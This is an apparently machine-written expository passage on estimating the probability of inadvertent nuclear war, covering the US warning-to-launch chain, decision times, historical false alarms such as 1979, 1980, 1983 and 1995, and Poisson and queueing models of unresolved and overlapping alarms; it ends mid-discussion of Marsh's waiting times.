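# Probabilistic Models of Inadvertent Nuclear War under Automated Warning and Launch

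## Inadvertent nuclear war and the steps from sensor to launch

An inadvertent nuclear war begins when a state wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that a first strike would wreck its missiles and cut its leaders off from any that survived. Both therefore put up satellites and radars to detect an attack, and kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, before the enemy's warheads could land. The danger comes from this ability to launch on sensor evidence, which can be wrong. Russia inherited the Soviet system, and both Russia and the United States kept this capability after the Cold War ended.

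Inadvertent nuclear war has never happened, but analysts have tried to estimate its probability since the early 1980s. Many of their calculations use the same sequence of steps, from a sensor alarm to a launch order.

### What counts as inadvertent

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes three routes into nuclear war. In a deliberate attack, leaders understand the situation accurately and choose to strike. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, a weapon's safeguards fail and it launches or explodes without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent attack, leaders respond to an attack that does not exist by giving a valid order, which crews carry out. This can happen even when all the safeguards work.

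Code locks, which the United States has used on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, prevent a rogue officer from using them, but not a president who has the right codes and mistakenly believes the country is under attack.

Other writers use "inadvertent" differently. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls escalation inadvertent when a state did not anticipate that its own actions would lead to it, for instance because a conventional strike crossed a rival's threshold. Under that definition, a launch on a false alarm would probably count as "accidental", SIPRI's term for mistaken or unauthorised actions. The older technical literature also tends to say "accidental". For example, Marsh (1985) studied the false-alarm case in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. Below, "inadvertent" refers only to the false-alarm case.

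### From a satellite to the president

The fullest public accounts of the American chain date from the 1980s, after a run of false alarms at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Armed Services Committee, and Marsh, a naval officer, timed its steps in a master's thesis. The equipment has since changed, but a 2011 military instruction on missile warning, which Hayes (2026) summarises in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes the same core design, with newer names for some of the conferences.

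The first sign of an attack is the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, which a satellite detects. Within about 30 seconds, a quick report flags a possible launch. Over the next minute and a half, a fuller report gives the probable launch point and direction. Computers at a ground station process the signal and send a message to the command posts, which in the 1980s were NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and an alternate site in Maryland.

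Any of the four duty officers can then call a Missile Display Conference, the lowest of three levels of alarm. The officers compare their screens and telephone the sensor site to ask whether its display matches. Most of these conferences are routine. NORAD's commander ends each one by judging whether the data indicate a threat to North America.

If they do, the commander convenes a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They try to establish the nature of the threat and start protecting the forces, for example by readying bombers for take-off. The commander states either high or low confidence in the warning. If confidence is high, the next step is a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president. Barrett and colleagues knew of no such conference ever taking place in the United States.

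The president then hears the assessment and the options, and can order a launch without anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

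The accounts disagree about when a Threat Assessment Conference is held, which affects the modelling. In the main paper by Barrett and colleagues, it follows corroboration by a second sensor system. In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander calls it as soon as the original sensor site confirms its reading, possibly before a second system has corroborated that reading. A past conference is therefore weaker evidence of a near-disaster if Marsh is right.

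### Two kinds of sensor and two kinds of error

A rule called dual phenomenology requires two physically different kinds of sensor to agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. Satellites detect heat, while ground radars detect solid objects in flight. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might resemble a rocket plume on an infrared detector, but it gives a radar no object to track.

The rule protects only against errors that arise in the sensors. A fault elsewhere in the system can make a command post's screen show missiles that no sensor has detected, as a bad chip did in June 1980. The rule also offers less protection in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), cite the command-and-control specialist Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the standing estimate of how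 likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two of these justified high confidence. In a severe enough crisis, the intelligence estimate could supply one indication and a single faulty sensor could supply the other.

Attack warning involves a trade-off between two errors: false alarms, which are warnings of attack when there is none, and missed attacks, which are real attacks that the warning system or its operators fail to recognise. Marsh held that making one error less likely always makes the other more likely. That is true for a given set of sensors and a given amount of time, but better sensors or more time to check their readings can reduce both.

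Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each miss 5% of real attacks, independently of each other. A commander who acts on a warning from either one will miss an attack only when both fail, which is 0.25% of the time. A commander who waits for both to give warning will miss an attack when either fails, which is 9.75% of the time, but will respond to far fewer false alarms.

So somebody has to choose a setting. The military instruction that Hayes summarises describes the relationship between doing the warning job and producing anomalous reports as "adjustable", and says that the potential for such reports can never be eliminated. It requires "unambiguous" warning of attacks on the United States itself. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, which arrive very quickly, it allows more false reports in exchange for speed. The setting can also change in a crisis. An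 operator at a regional warning unit must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis.

### Decision time

Decision time is the interval between adequate evidence of an attack and the last moment at which a launch order can still be carried out. Estimates of it start from the missile's flight time. Marsh put this at 25 to 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and 9 to 12 minutes for one launched from a submarine near the coast. The Congressional Research Service gives similar figures of around 30 minutes for the first and perhaps half that for the second.

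Marsh's schedule for a 30-minute missile flight leaves the president between 14 and 21 minutes to decide. First detection takes 2 minutes, and the computers take another half minute to evaluate it. A radar picks up the missile 3 to 7 minutes later, and NORAD's commander needs half a minute to assess the result. Once the president has decided, it takes 3 to 6 minutes to encode the launch order, decode it, check that it is genuine and operate the missiles. The longer figure allows for shock and disbelief among the crews.

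The same subtraction for a 12-minute submarine missile leaves 3 minutes at best, and none if the radar is slow or the launch crews need their full 6 minutes. A flatter flight path leaves even less time, because the missile comes into the radar's view later.

These numbers are generous because Marsh assumed that communications stay intact until impact and that each conference takes a minute or two. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes, even if the missiles came from Russian territory.

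The time left to decide also depends on how much evidence a state requires. Launch on warning and launch under attack both mean launching before impact, but the first requires evidence from only one family of sensors, while the second requires confirmation from another. Launch under attack therefore gives the leader better evidence but less time, because the decision starts later and the deadline is the same. The supplement by Barrett and colleagues gives estimates for both postures, which they adapted from an earlier model by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott.

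| Country warned, and type of missile | Launch under attack: best guess (range), minutes | Launch on warning: best guess (range), minutes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 20.25 (15–25.5) |
| United States, submarine | 0 (0–2.5) | 3.25 (0–5.5) |
| Russia, land-based | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Russia, submarine | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

For land-based missiles, the two postures differ by 3 to 7 minutes, which is exactly Marsh's figure for the wait for radar, the second sensor. For Russia facing missiles from a nearby submarine, giving up the second sensor adds no time, since the best guess is zero minutes either way.

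Many writers use these labels loosely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, applies "launch under attack" to any launch after a warning and before a detonation, however many sensors agree. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* describes the American posture as "launch on warning". Marsh, who used the stricter definitions, said that the United States had a policy of launch under attack. Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries wait for warnings from two types of sensors in calm periods but only one in a crisis. They conceded that outsiders cannot be sure of this and that planners may deliberately maintain the uncertainty.

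Neither posture obliges a president to fire. The United States has submarines and other forces that could survive a first strike, so a president may "ride out" the attack and retaliate later. Dumbacher also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president chooses to retaliate but orders the military to wait until a set time. She doubts that the military would adopt it. Any estimate of inadvertent war has to include some probability that a leader who believes the warning will still wait, and there is very little evidence about that probability.

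### Where a machine could take over

The chain has four stages that a machine could complete without a person's approval: detection, assessment, authorisation and launch.

Current American systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), and artificial intelligence could change how the military processes, verifies and presents the results. These tasks overlap with assessment, which in the 1980s meant people comparing screens and making telephone calls. Hart and Goldwater found this reassuring because trained staff judged the data at every step and only they could direct a response. Dumbacher thinks early warning, planning and the merging of intelligence data are among the likelier places for machine learning to enter the American system. There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack,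 and she expects good training data to be hard to produce.

Some governments have set limits on automating authorisation. American policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle in 2024. By SIPRI's count in June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intend to keep human control over such decisions. As for launch, Marsh stressed that the warning computers were entirely separate from those that controlled the missiles. The Soviet Union came closer to connecting warning to launch with Dead Hand, a system meant to allow retaliation after the leadership had been cut off or killed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) reports that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks to manage it.

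Automation has a different effect at each stage. Automated detection changes the number of false alarms. Automated assessment changes how quickly and reliably people can dismiss an alarm. Automatic launch would shorten the final 3 to 6 minutes, which would give the president more time. Automatic authorisation replaces a leader's reluctance with a programmed rule and removes the last point at which a person can stop an alarm from leading to a launch.

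### Rates and probabilities

The mathematics that turns this chain into a number is fairly simple. It starts with a rate, the average number of events per year. Analysts usually assume that false alarms form a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per year, the probability of at least one event in a year is

1 − exp(−r)

where exp(−r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −r. To see why, cut the year into n short slices. The chance of no event in one slice is about 1 − r/n, so the chance of none all year is (1 − r/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−r) as the slices shrink. For a period of t years, rt takes the place of r.

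If false alarms from separate sources, such as the American and Russian warning systems, arrive independently, the total rate is the sum of their rates. When alarms form a Poisson process with rate r and each has a probability p of leading to a launch, independently of the others, launches also form a Poisson process, with rate r × p.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has two serious false alarms a year and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a launch. The launch rate is then 0.002 per year, and the annual probability of a launch is 1 − exp(−0.002), or 0.001998. The rate and the probability are nearly equal for rare events but not for common ones. Serious alarms occur at a rate of two per year, but the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. The average wait for a launch is 500 years, but the probability of one within the first 50 years is 1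 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weak point, because the events that operators must sort through come in bursts, which are most likely when leaders are already tense and readier to believe a warning. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missile launches seen in a quiet shift at the American base that runs the warning satellites, while in recent wars the combatants have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. Barrett and colleagues partly account for the changing rate by estimating separate launch rates for calm periods and for crises, then adding the two.

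## What the false-alarm records show

A launch rate calculated this way can be no more accurate than the alarm count it uses. The main public count covers the American system from 1977 to 1983. The Air Force's Space Command supplied the figures in a letter, and Marsh printed them in her thesis.

### The NORAD counts

| Year | Routine conferences | Missile Display Conferences | Threat Assessment Conferences |
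|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven routine conferences a day. According to Hart and Goldwater, these dealt with changes to the sensors or with physical events that a sensor had picked up but that did not look like a threatening launch. Officers held the Missile Display Conferences in the table when a detection might have threatened North America.

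These rose sixfold, from less than one a week to nearly five. Marsh gave three reasons: more sensitive sensors had come into use, and operators had to keep calibrating and testing them; the Soviet Union was testing more missiles; and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a conference. She did not say how much each contributed, although they have different implications for the risk. More sensitive sensors may well produce more false alarms, but a Soviet test is a real launch that the system has detected correctly, and new criteria change only the count.

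Real missile launches may have prompted a large share of the 78 Missile Display Conferences held in 1979. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown mentioned about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed in conference because of their direction. If each launch led to a Missile Display Conference, launches would account for most of the 1979 total.

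The absence of Threat Assessment Conferences after 1980 does not show that the faults stopped. Until then, NORAD had called these conferences even when the sensor site did not confirm the threat. By 1985, Marsh wrote, the commander would probably end the process if the site detected nothing. The same fault could therefore have led to a conference in 1979 but not in 1983. Bruce Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

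Marsh treated all six Threat Assessment Conferences as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater's list of the four conferences from 1979 and 1980 contradicts this in two cases. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the projected "fan" of one missile's track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

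Even the total of six is doubtful. A computer mistake at a radar set off a conference on 21 June 1978, which Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes as the third that year. NORAD's table lists only two for all of 1978.

The timing also fits poorly with a constant rate. If six conferences fell at random over seven years, all six would land within three consecutive years only about 3% of the time.

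Popular accounts often quote larger numbers: 20,784 false indications of attack between 1977 and 1984, of which 1,152 were serious. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, traces the 20,784 figure in a footnote to a 1986 newsletter from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. According to the newsletter, more than 5% of the indications needed a second look, which is consistent with the figure of 1,152.

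Marsh's table adds up to 17,796 routine conferences and 999 Missile Display Conferences. Subtracting these from the popular totals of 20,784 and 1,152 leaves 2,988 and 153 for 1984. The 2,988 is in line with the preceding years, so 20,784 is very probably Marsh's routine total plus the count for 1984. The 153 is harder to accept, because it implies a 40% drop from 1983 after six years of increases.

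If this reading is right, the popular claim is wrong in two ways. NORAD used the term "false alarm" only for displays that showed missiles heading for defended territory when there were none, not for routine displays. The table also counts the two kinds of conference separately, so the 1,152 are not a subset of the 20,784.

### Four incidents

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began inside NORAD's computers. According to the National Security Archive, technicians were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The usual account, which *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) repeats, is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive considers this a distortion. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015)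 stresses how convincing the false attack looked, with missiles apparently heading for command centres, bomber bases and missile fields.

The alarm ended because officers could check it against raw sensor data. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of this data directly, along with NORAD's processed version, and within a minute officers there noticed that the two disagreed. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. These details come from Brown's report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

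Accounts differ on whether American nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. Brown wrote that none did. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he was defending his department.

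In June 1980 the fault was in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a bad chip in the device that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Strategic Air Command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines shortly after the first indication.

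According to Brown, officers recognised the error within two or three minutes. The sensors had registered nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the screens at different command posts did not match. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference is therefore not always a sign that war was close.

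The fault recurred three days later, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the cause. Until then, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. It added a display to show this and changed the format of the test messages.

The best-known story from this period is hard to date. In a memoir, the former White House aide Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979. Kimball, who revised his essay after further documents were released, places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and 2,200 is the sort of number the bad chip produced.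 But Kimball attributes the alarm to simulation software, which caused the November one.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensor itself. A satellite was watching the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that rising missiles would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a base in Montana reflected sunlight into the sensor when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up near the autumn equinox. The system reported one launch and then four more.

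Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that validated the satellite's warnings. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and took no action. Soviet radars could not yet have contradicted the satellite, because radar could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes after a satellite could detect the launch.

It is unclear whether the warnings went further than Petrov. Forden and colleagues think they may have gone automatically to the General Staff, who seem to have been telephoning him for information. But *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on GlobalSecurity.org, states that no false warning left the satellite subsystem. If the General Staff already had the warning, Petrov was one of several human checks.

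On 25 January 1995, Russian radars correctly tracked a real rocket but misidentified it. NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched it from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. On low-resolution radar, its speed, altitude and discarded parts resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. It was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the United States would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

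President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Forden and colleagues believe Russia's satellites provided reassurance by showing that no missiles had left the American missile fields. The satellites could not monitor the oceans, where Tridents might be launched, which may explain why the alert lasted about 10 minutes. Their account is a reconstruction, because Russia had released no official details when they wrote.

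Barrett and colleagues roughly equate the 1983 alarm with an American Threat Assessment Conference and the 1995 alarm with a Missile Attack Conference.

### Luck or safeguards

Analysts disagree about whether these alarms ended harmlessly because of good safeguards or good luck. American officials credited the safeguards. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrects errors before they cascade dangerously, and in 1980 that nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. More recently, an opinion piece on the defence website Warrior Maven called claims that false alarms nearly caused nuclear war greatly exaggerated, partly because no Missile Attack Conference has ever taken place.

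Kimball thinks the world was lucky. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome depended on circumstances outside anyone's control. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been in crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan also thinks that officials prefer to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the design of the system.

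*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that Sagan did not have documents the government has since declassified. At least one supports his concern. After the 1979 alarm, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alarms were not rare and that there was a disturbing "complacency" about handling them.

The absence of a launch leaves the chance of a launch per alarm uncertain. Suppose every alarm has the same chance of ending in a launch, independently of the others. Six Threat Assessment Conferences without a launch are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 39% per conference. Using the 999 Missile Display Conferences instead lowers the upper limit to 0.3%, but most of those conferences probably tested the safeguards very little.

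In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working, their data contradicted the false display almost at once, and officers at several command posts noticed, so these incidents make a strong case for safeguards. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that space-based sensors helped to resolve three of the four alarms, but in 1983 a satellite caused the alarm. The response then depended heavily on Petrov's belief that an American attack would begin with many missiles. That belief would have given him no reason to dismiss a false display of hundreds of missiles, like the one at NORAD in 1979.

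During a false radar alarm on 3 October 1979, NORAD reported high confidence that a submarine-launched missile was about to land off the Oregon coast. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called a higher-level conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, so he decided against it.

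Brown argued that the system was designed to let human judgement override computer mistakes. On that view, the duty officer and Petrov were both doing their jobs. But both departed from procedure (Petrov by his own later account), and a different officer might have followed it. The credit the safeguards deserve depends on how reliably other people would make the same choice, and a handful of incidents is too few to establish that.

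Two other dangers get less attention in this dispute. An alert in one country could alarm the other, and officers could miss a real attack. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. On the second danger, Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts even after officers had recognised the June 1980 data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed erroneous data.

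### What the record lacks

The American counts end in 1983, or in 1984 if the Center for Defense Information's totals are right. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues still relied on the 1977–1983 figures. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) released more documents, but they cover only 1977 to 1980.

Even the records for those years have gaps. The Archive's 2012 collection revealed a further false alarm in May 1980, whose details were still classified. Hart and Goldwater also found that, before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year.

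Much less is publicly known about Soviet and Russian false alarms. Forden and colleagues found that some Russians denied there had been any. The GlobalSecurity.org list has ten numbered entries from 1978 to 2015, but it reads like a machine translation and lacks its original references, so it is weak evidence for any single event. It also omits the Norwegian rocket.

Some of the list's entries resemble the American faults. In March 1979, eight months before the NORAD simulation, a Soviet crew reportedly switched a reserve computer to combat mode while a simulated missile track was still running. In July 1978, a Chinese test missile that was going to land in China set off a 25-second attack warning because the programmers had simplified the Soviet border to save computer memory. The list attributes a false warning in 2012 to programs that did not work together properly, and reports a similar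 incident in August 2015.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many American mishaps remain unknown because military personnel wanted to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. The official counts may therefore leave out real faults, even though they include many events that were never false alarms.

All these counts, memos and lists concern the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia. A modeller who uses them to study another nuclear state has to assume that that state's sensors, computers and crews produce false alarms at a similar rate.

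## Models of false alarms that outlast the decision time

Estimating the probability of war from a count of alarms requires specifying how an alarm could lead to a launch. In the model that the political scientist Michael Wallace, the computer scientist Brian Crissey and the mathematician Linn Sennott developed in the mid-1980s, a false alarm does no harm if officers discover that it is false before the decision time runs out. If they are still checking when time runs out, the leader has to launch or wait without knowing whether missiles are coming.

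This approach needs three numbers: how often alarms occur, how long officers take to resolve one, and how long the leader has to decide. NORAD's counts give a rough value for the first, and missile timetables give one for the third. Researchers outside the warning system had to guess how long officers took, and the results depend heavily on that guess.

### The deadline formula

Let w be the decision time and y the mean resolution time, the average number of minutes officers need to establish that an alarm is false. The simplest assumption is that officers are equally likely to resolve an open alarm in any given minute, however long they have already spent on it. In a very short interval of d minutes, their chance of resolving it is d/y.

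This is the mathematics of a Poisson process again, with resolutions arriving at an average rate of 1/y per minute. The chance that an alarm is still open after w minutes is the chance that no resolution has arrived by then:

exp(−w/y)

Resolution times of this kind follow an exponential distribution. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader has 11 minutes to decide, about 4.3% of alarms outlast the decision time. With 16 minutes, about 1% do.

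If alarms form a Poisson process with rate r per year, unresolved alarms also form one, with rate r × exp(−w/y). Over a period of t years, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−r × t × exp(−w/y))

Barrett and colleagues later built the same formula into their own model.

### A crisis under launch on warning

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, applied this reasoning to a superpower crisis. In their model of the warning and launch sequence, leaders had almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. They cited evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into that posture. Using NORAD's data, they estimated about a 50% chance that a long crisis would produce a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike.

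A crisis lowers the standard of evidence for a launch. Under launch on warning, evidence from one type of sensor is enough, so an unresolved satellite alarm could by itself seem to justify a launch. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD worried that saboteurs could be behind an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated such a failure as a positive sign of attack.

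The 50% is the chance of a dangerous alarm once a long crisis is under way, not an annual probability of war. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen. If one happened every 50 years, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of a crisis with a dangerous alarm would be about 1% a year. The chance of war would be lower still if leaders sometimes waited instead of launching.

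An illustrative example shows how the formula can produce a figure of this size. NORAD's highest annual count was 255 Missile Display Conferences, in 1983. At that rate, there would be about 21 alarms in a 30-day crisis, which is how long American forces stayed on heightened alert over Cuba in 1962. With a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes and a decision time of 11 minutes, the expected number of alarms still unresolved when the decision time ends is 0.9, and the chance of at least one is about 60%. With a decision time of 16 minutes, the chance falls to 19%.

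For Moscow facing land-based missiles, Wallace and colleagues' best guesses of the decision time are 11 minutes under launch under attack and 16 minutes under launch on warning. Under launch under attack, a leader whose satellites report missiles while the radars detect nothing has no grounds to launch, even when time has run out, so the example does not favour launch on warning despite its five extra minutes. The 60% is better read as the risk under launch on warning when the leader has less time than expected, since 11 minutes is well within the range of 9 to 23 that they allowed for that posture.

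Submarine missiles are much more dangerous than land-based ones in this model. Under launch on warning, the best guesses for Washington's decision time are 20.25 minutes for a land-based missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine missile. If false alarms take a mean of 3.5 minutes to resolve, only 0.3% outlast the longer time, but 40% outlast the shorter one. If all 21 alarms in the example looked like land-based missiles, the chance that at least one would outlast the decision time would be about 6%. That chance would reach 50% if 8% of the alarms, fewer than two, looked like submarine missiles. Wallace and colleagues therefore urged the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times, as well as to communicate better in a crisis.

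### How long alarms last

The average resolution time was not public, so Sennott had to assume one. As Sennott explains in *Overlapping False Alarms*, an essay from later in the 1980s, there were reports that officers typically needed at least one minute to resolve an alarm, and at least one alarm was known to have lasted six. The figure of 3.5 minutes is halfway between the two. Because it is not an average of measured durations, it could be far from the true mean.

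The table repeats the worked example, with 255 alarms a year and a 30-day crisis, for several mean resolution times.

| Mean resolution time | Chance of an unresolved alarm, 11-minute decision time | Chance of an unresolved alarm, 16-minute decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.035% | 0.0002% |
| 2 minutes | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3.5 minutes | 60% | 19% |
| 6 minutes | 96% | 77% |

So the model can give a probability anywhere from negligible to nearly 1 within the range that Sennott considered reasonable. Marsh estimated that a Missile Display Conference would take about two minutes, including the call to the sensor site, if officers readily agreed and nothing conflicted. With a mean of two minutes, the 60% falls to 8%. The serious alarms took longer. The one on 3 June 1980 ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, according to computer scientist Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and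 Nuclear War*.

NORAD's logs could show whether the exponential model and the 3.5-minute mean are right. If they are, about 11 of the 255 alarms in 1983 should have stayed open for more than 11 minutes. If officers closed nearly all of them within five minutes, the example greatly overstates the risk.

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its mean. The formula implies that an alarm open for ten minutes is as easy to resolve as a new one, but the alarms still open after ten minutes are probably the hard ones. Officers can dismiss a false display with a telephone call if the sensor site has detected nothing, but a call may not help when the sensor is tracking a real object. In October 1960, for example, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. Borning notes that nobody had considered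 the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

Suppose that 95% of alarms are easy and take a mean of 2 minutes to resolve, while 5% are hard and take a mean of 32 minutes. The overall mean is still 3.5 minutes. With an 11-minute decision time, the chance of an unresolved alarm in the 30-day crisis is 56%, close to the original 60%. Extending the decision time to 16 minutes reduces the chance only to 47%, rather than the 19% given by the simple formula. With this mix of alarms, a few extra minutes help much less than the simple formula suggests, and it is better to find out why the hard alarms take so long to resolve.

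The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In the example, using the 1977 count of 43 alarms instead of the 1983 count lowers the chance from 60% to 14%. A crisis could also bring a burst of alarms that neither year's average reflects.

### Alarms that overlap

Sennott also considered a second danger: a new alarm may arrive before officers have cleared the last one. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay in the same collection, explains why this might matter. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American military received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were a small escort for Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure,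 and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. But people treated the coincidence as evidence that the events were connected.

Sennott used queueing theory to estimate how often alarms overlap, treating alarms as customers and the command system as a single clerk who serves them one at a time. An overlap occurs when a customer has to wait.

The approximate rate is easy to derive. With r alarms a year and a mean resolution time of y, measured in years, an alarm is open for a fraction ry of the time. Each new alarm therefore has a chance of about ry of arriving while another is open, and overlaps occur at a rate of

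r × r × y

The data that Sennott used show an average of 144 alarms a year from 1977 to 1984. At that rate, officers spend 504 minutes a year dealing with alarms. A new alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in those minutes, so an overlap happens about once every seven years. Overlaps increase with the square of the alarm rate, so doubling the number of alarms makes overlaps four times as frequent. Sennott's figures range from one overlap in 6,000 years at five alarms a year to one in 1.7 years at 300 alarms a year.

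The same method gives the chance that dual phenomenology fails. Sennott counted a failure whenever a radar false alarm arrived before officers had resolved a satellite false alarm. The order matters because satellites would detect a real attack first. The yearly failure rate is the number of satellite false alarms per year times the number of radar false alarms per year times y. If each system has 100 false alarms a year, the expected wait for a failure is 15 years, and if each has 10, it is 1,500 years. NORAD's published totals do not separate satellite alarms from radar alarms, so it is hard to tell which case is more realistic.

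Most overlaps, however, would not look much like an attack. A satellite glint over Siberia and a radar echo off California might occur in the same three minutes without supporting each other. With Sennott's 3.5 minutes, the yearly conference counts imply about 1.2 overlaps from 1977 to 1983. If any occurred, none led to a Missile Attack Conference. Marsh argued that a second alarm could be reassuring, because officers who had just dismissed the first would take it as further evidence of a broken system. The coincidence of 1956 had the opposite effect because it came during a political crisis, when officials already feared war.

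### Marsh's waiting times

Marsh set much stricter requirements for an overlap and found a much lower risk. Her thesis assumed peacetime throughout and calculated the expected time until an accidental nuclear war for the United States under each launch posture.

For launch on warning, Marsh estimated a rate of one false alarm a year from the six Threat Assessment Conferences in six years. If the president launched every time, the expected wait for a mistaken launch would be one year. She called this a lower bound because an alarm unconfirmed by a second kind of sensor would have to last long enough to persuade a president to act on a low-confidence assessment, so the true wait could be ten years or ten thousand.

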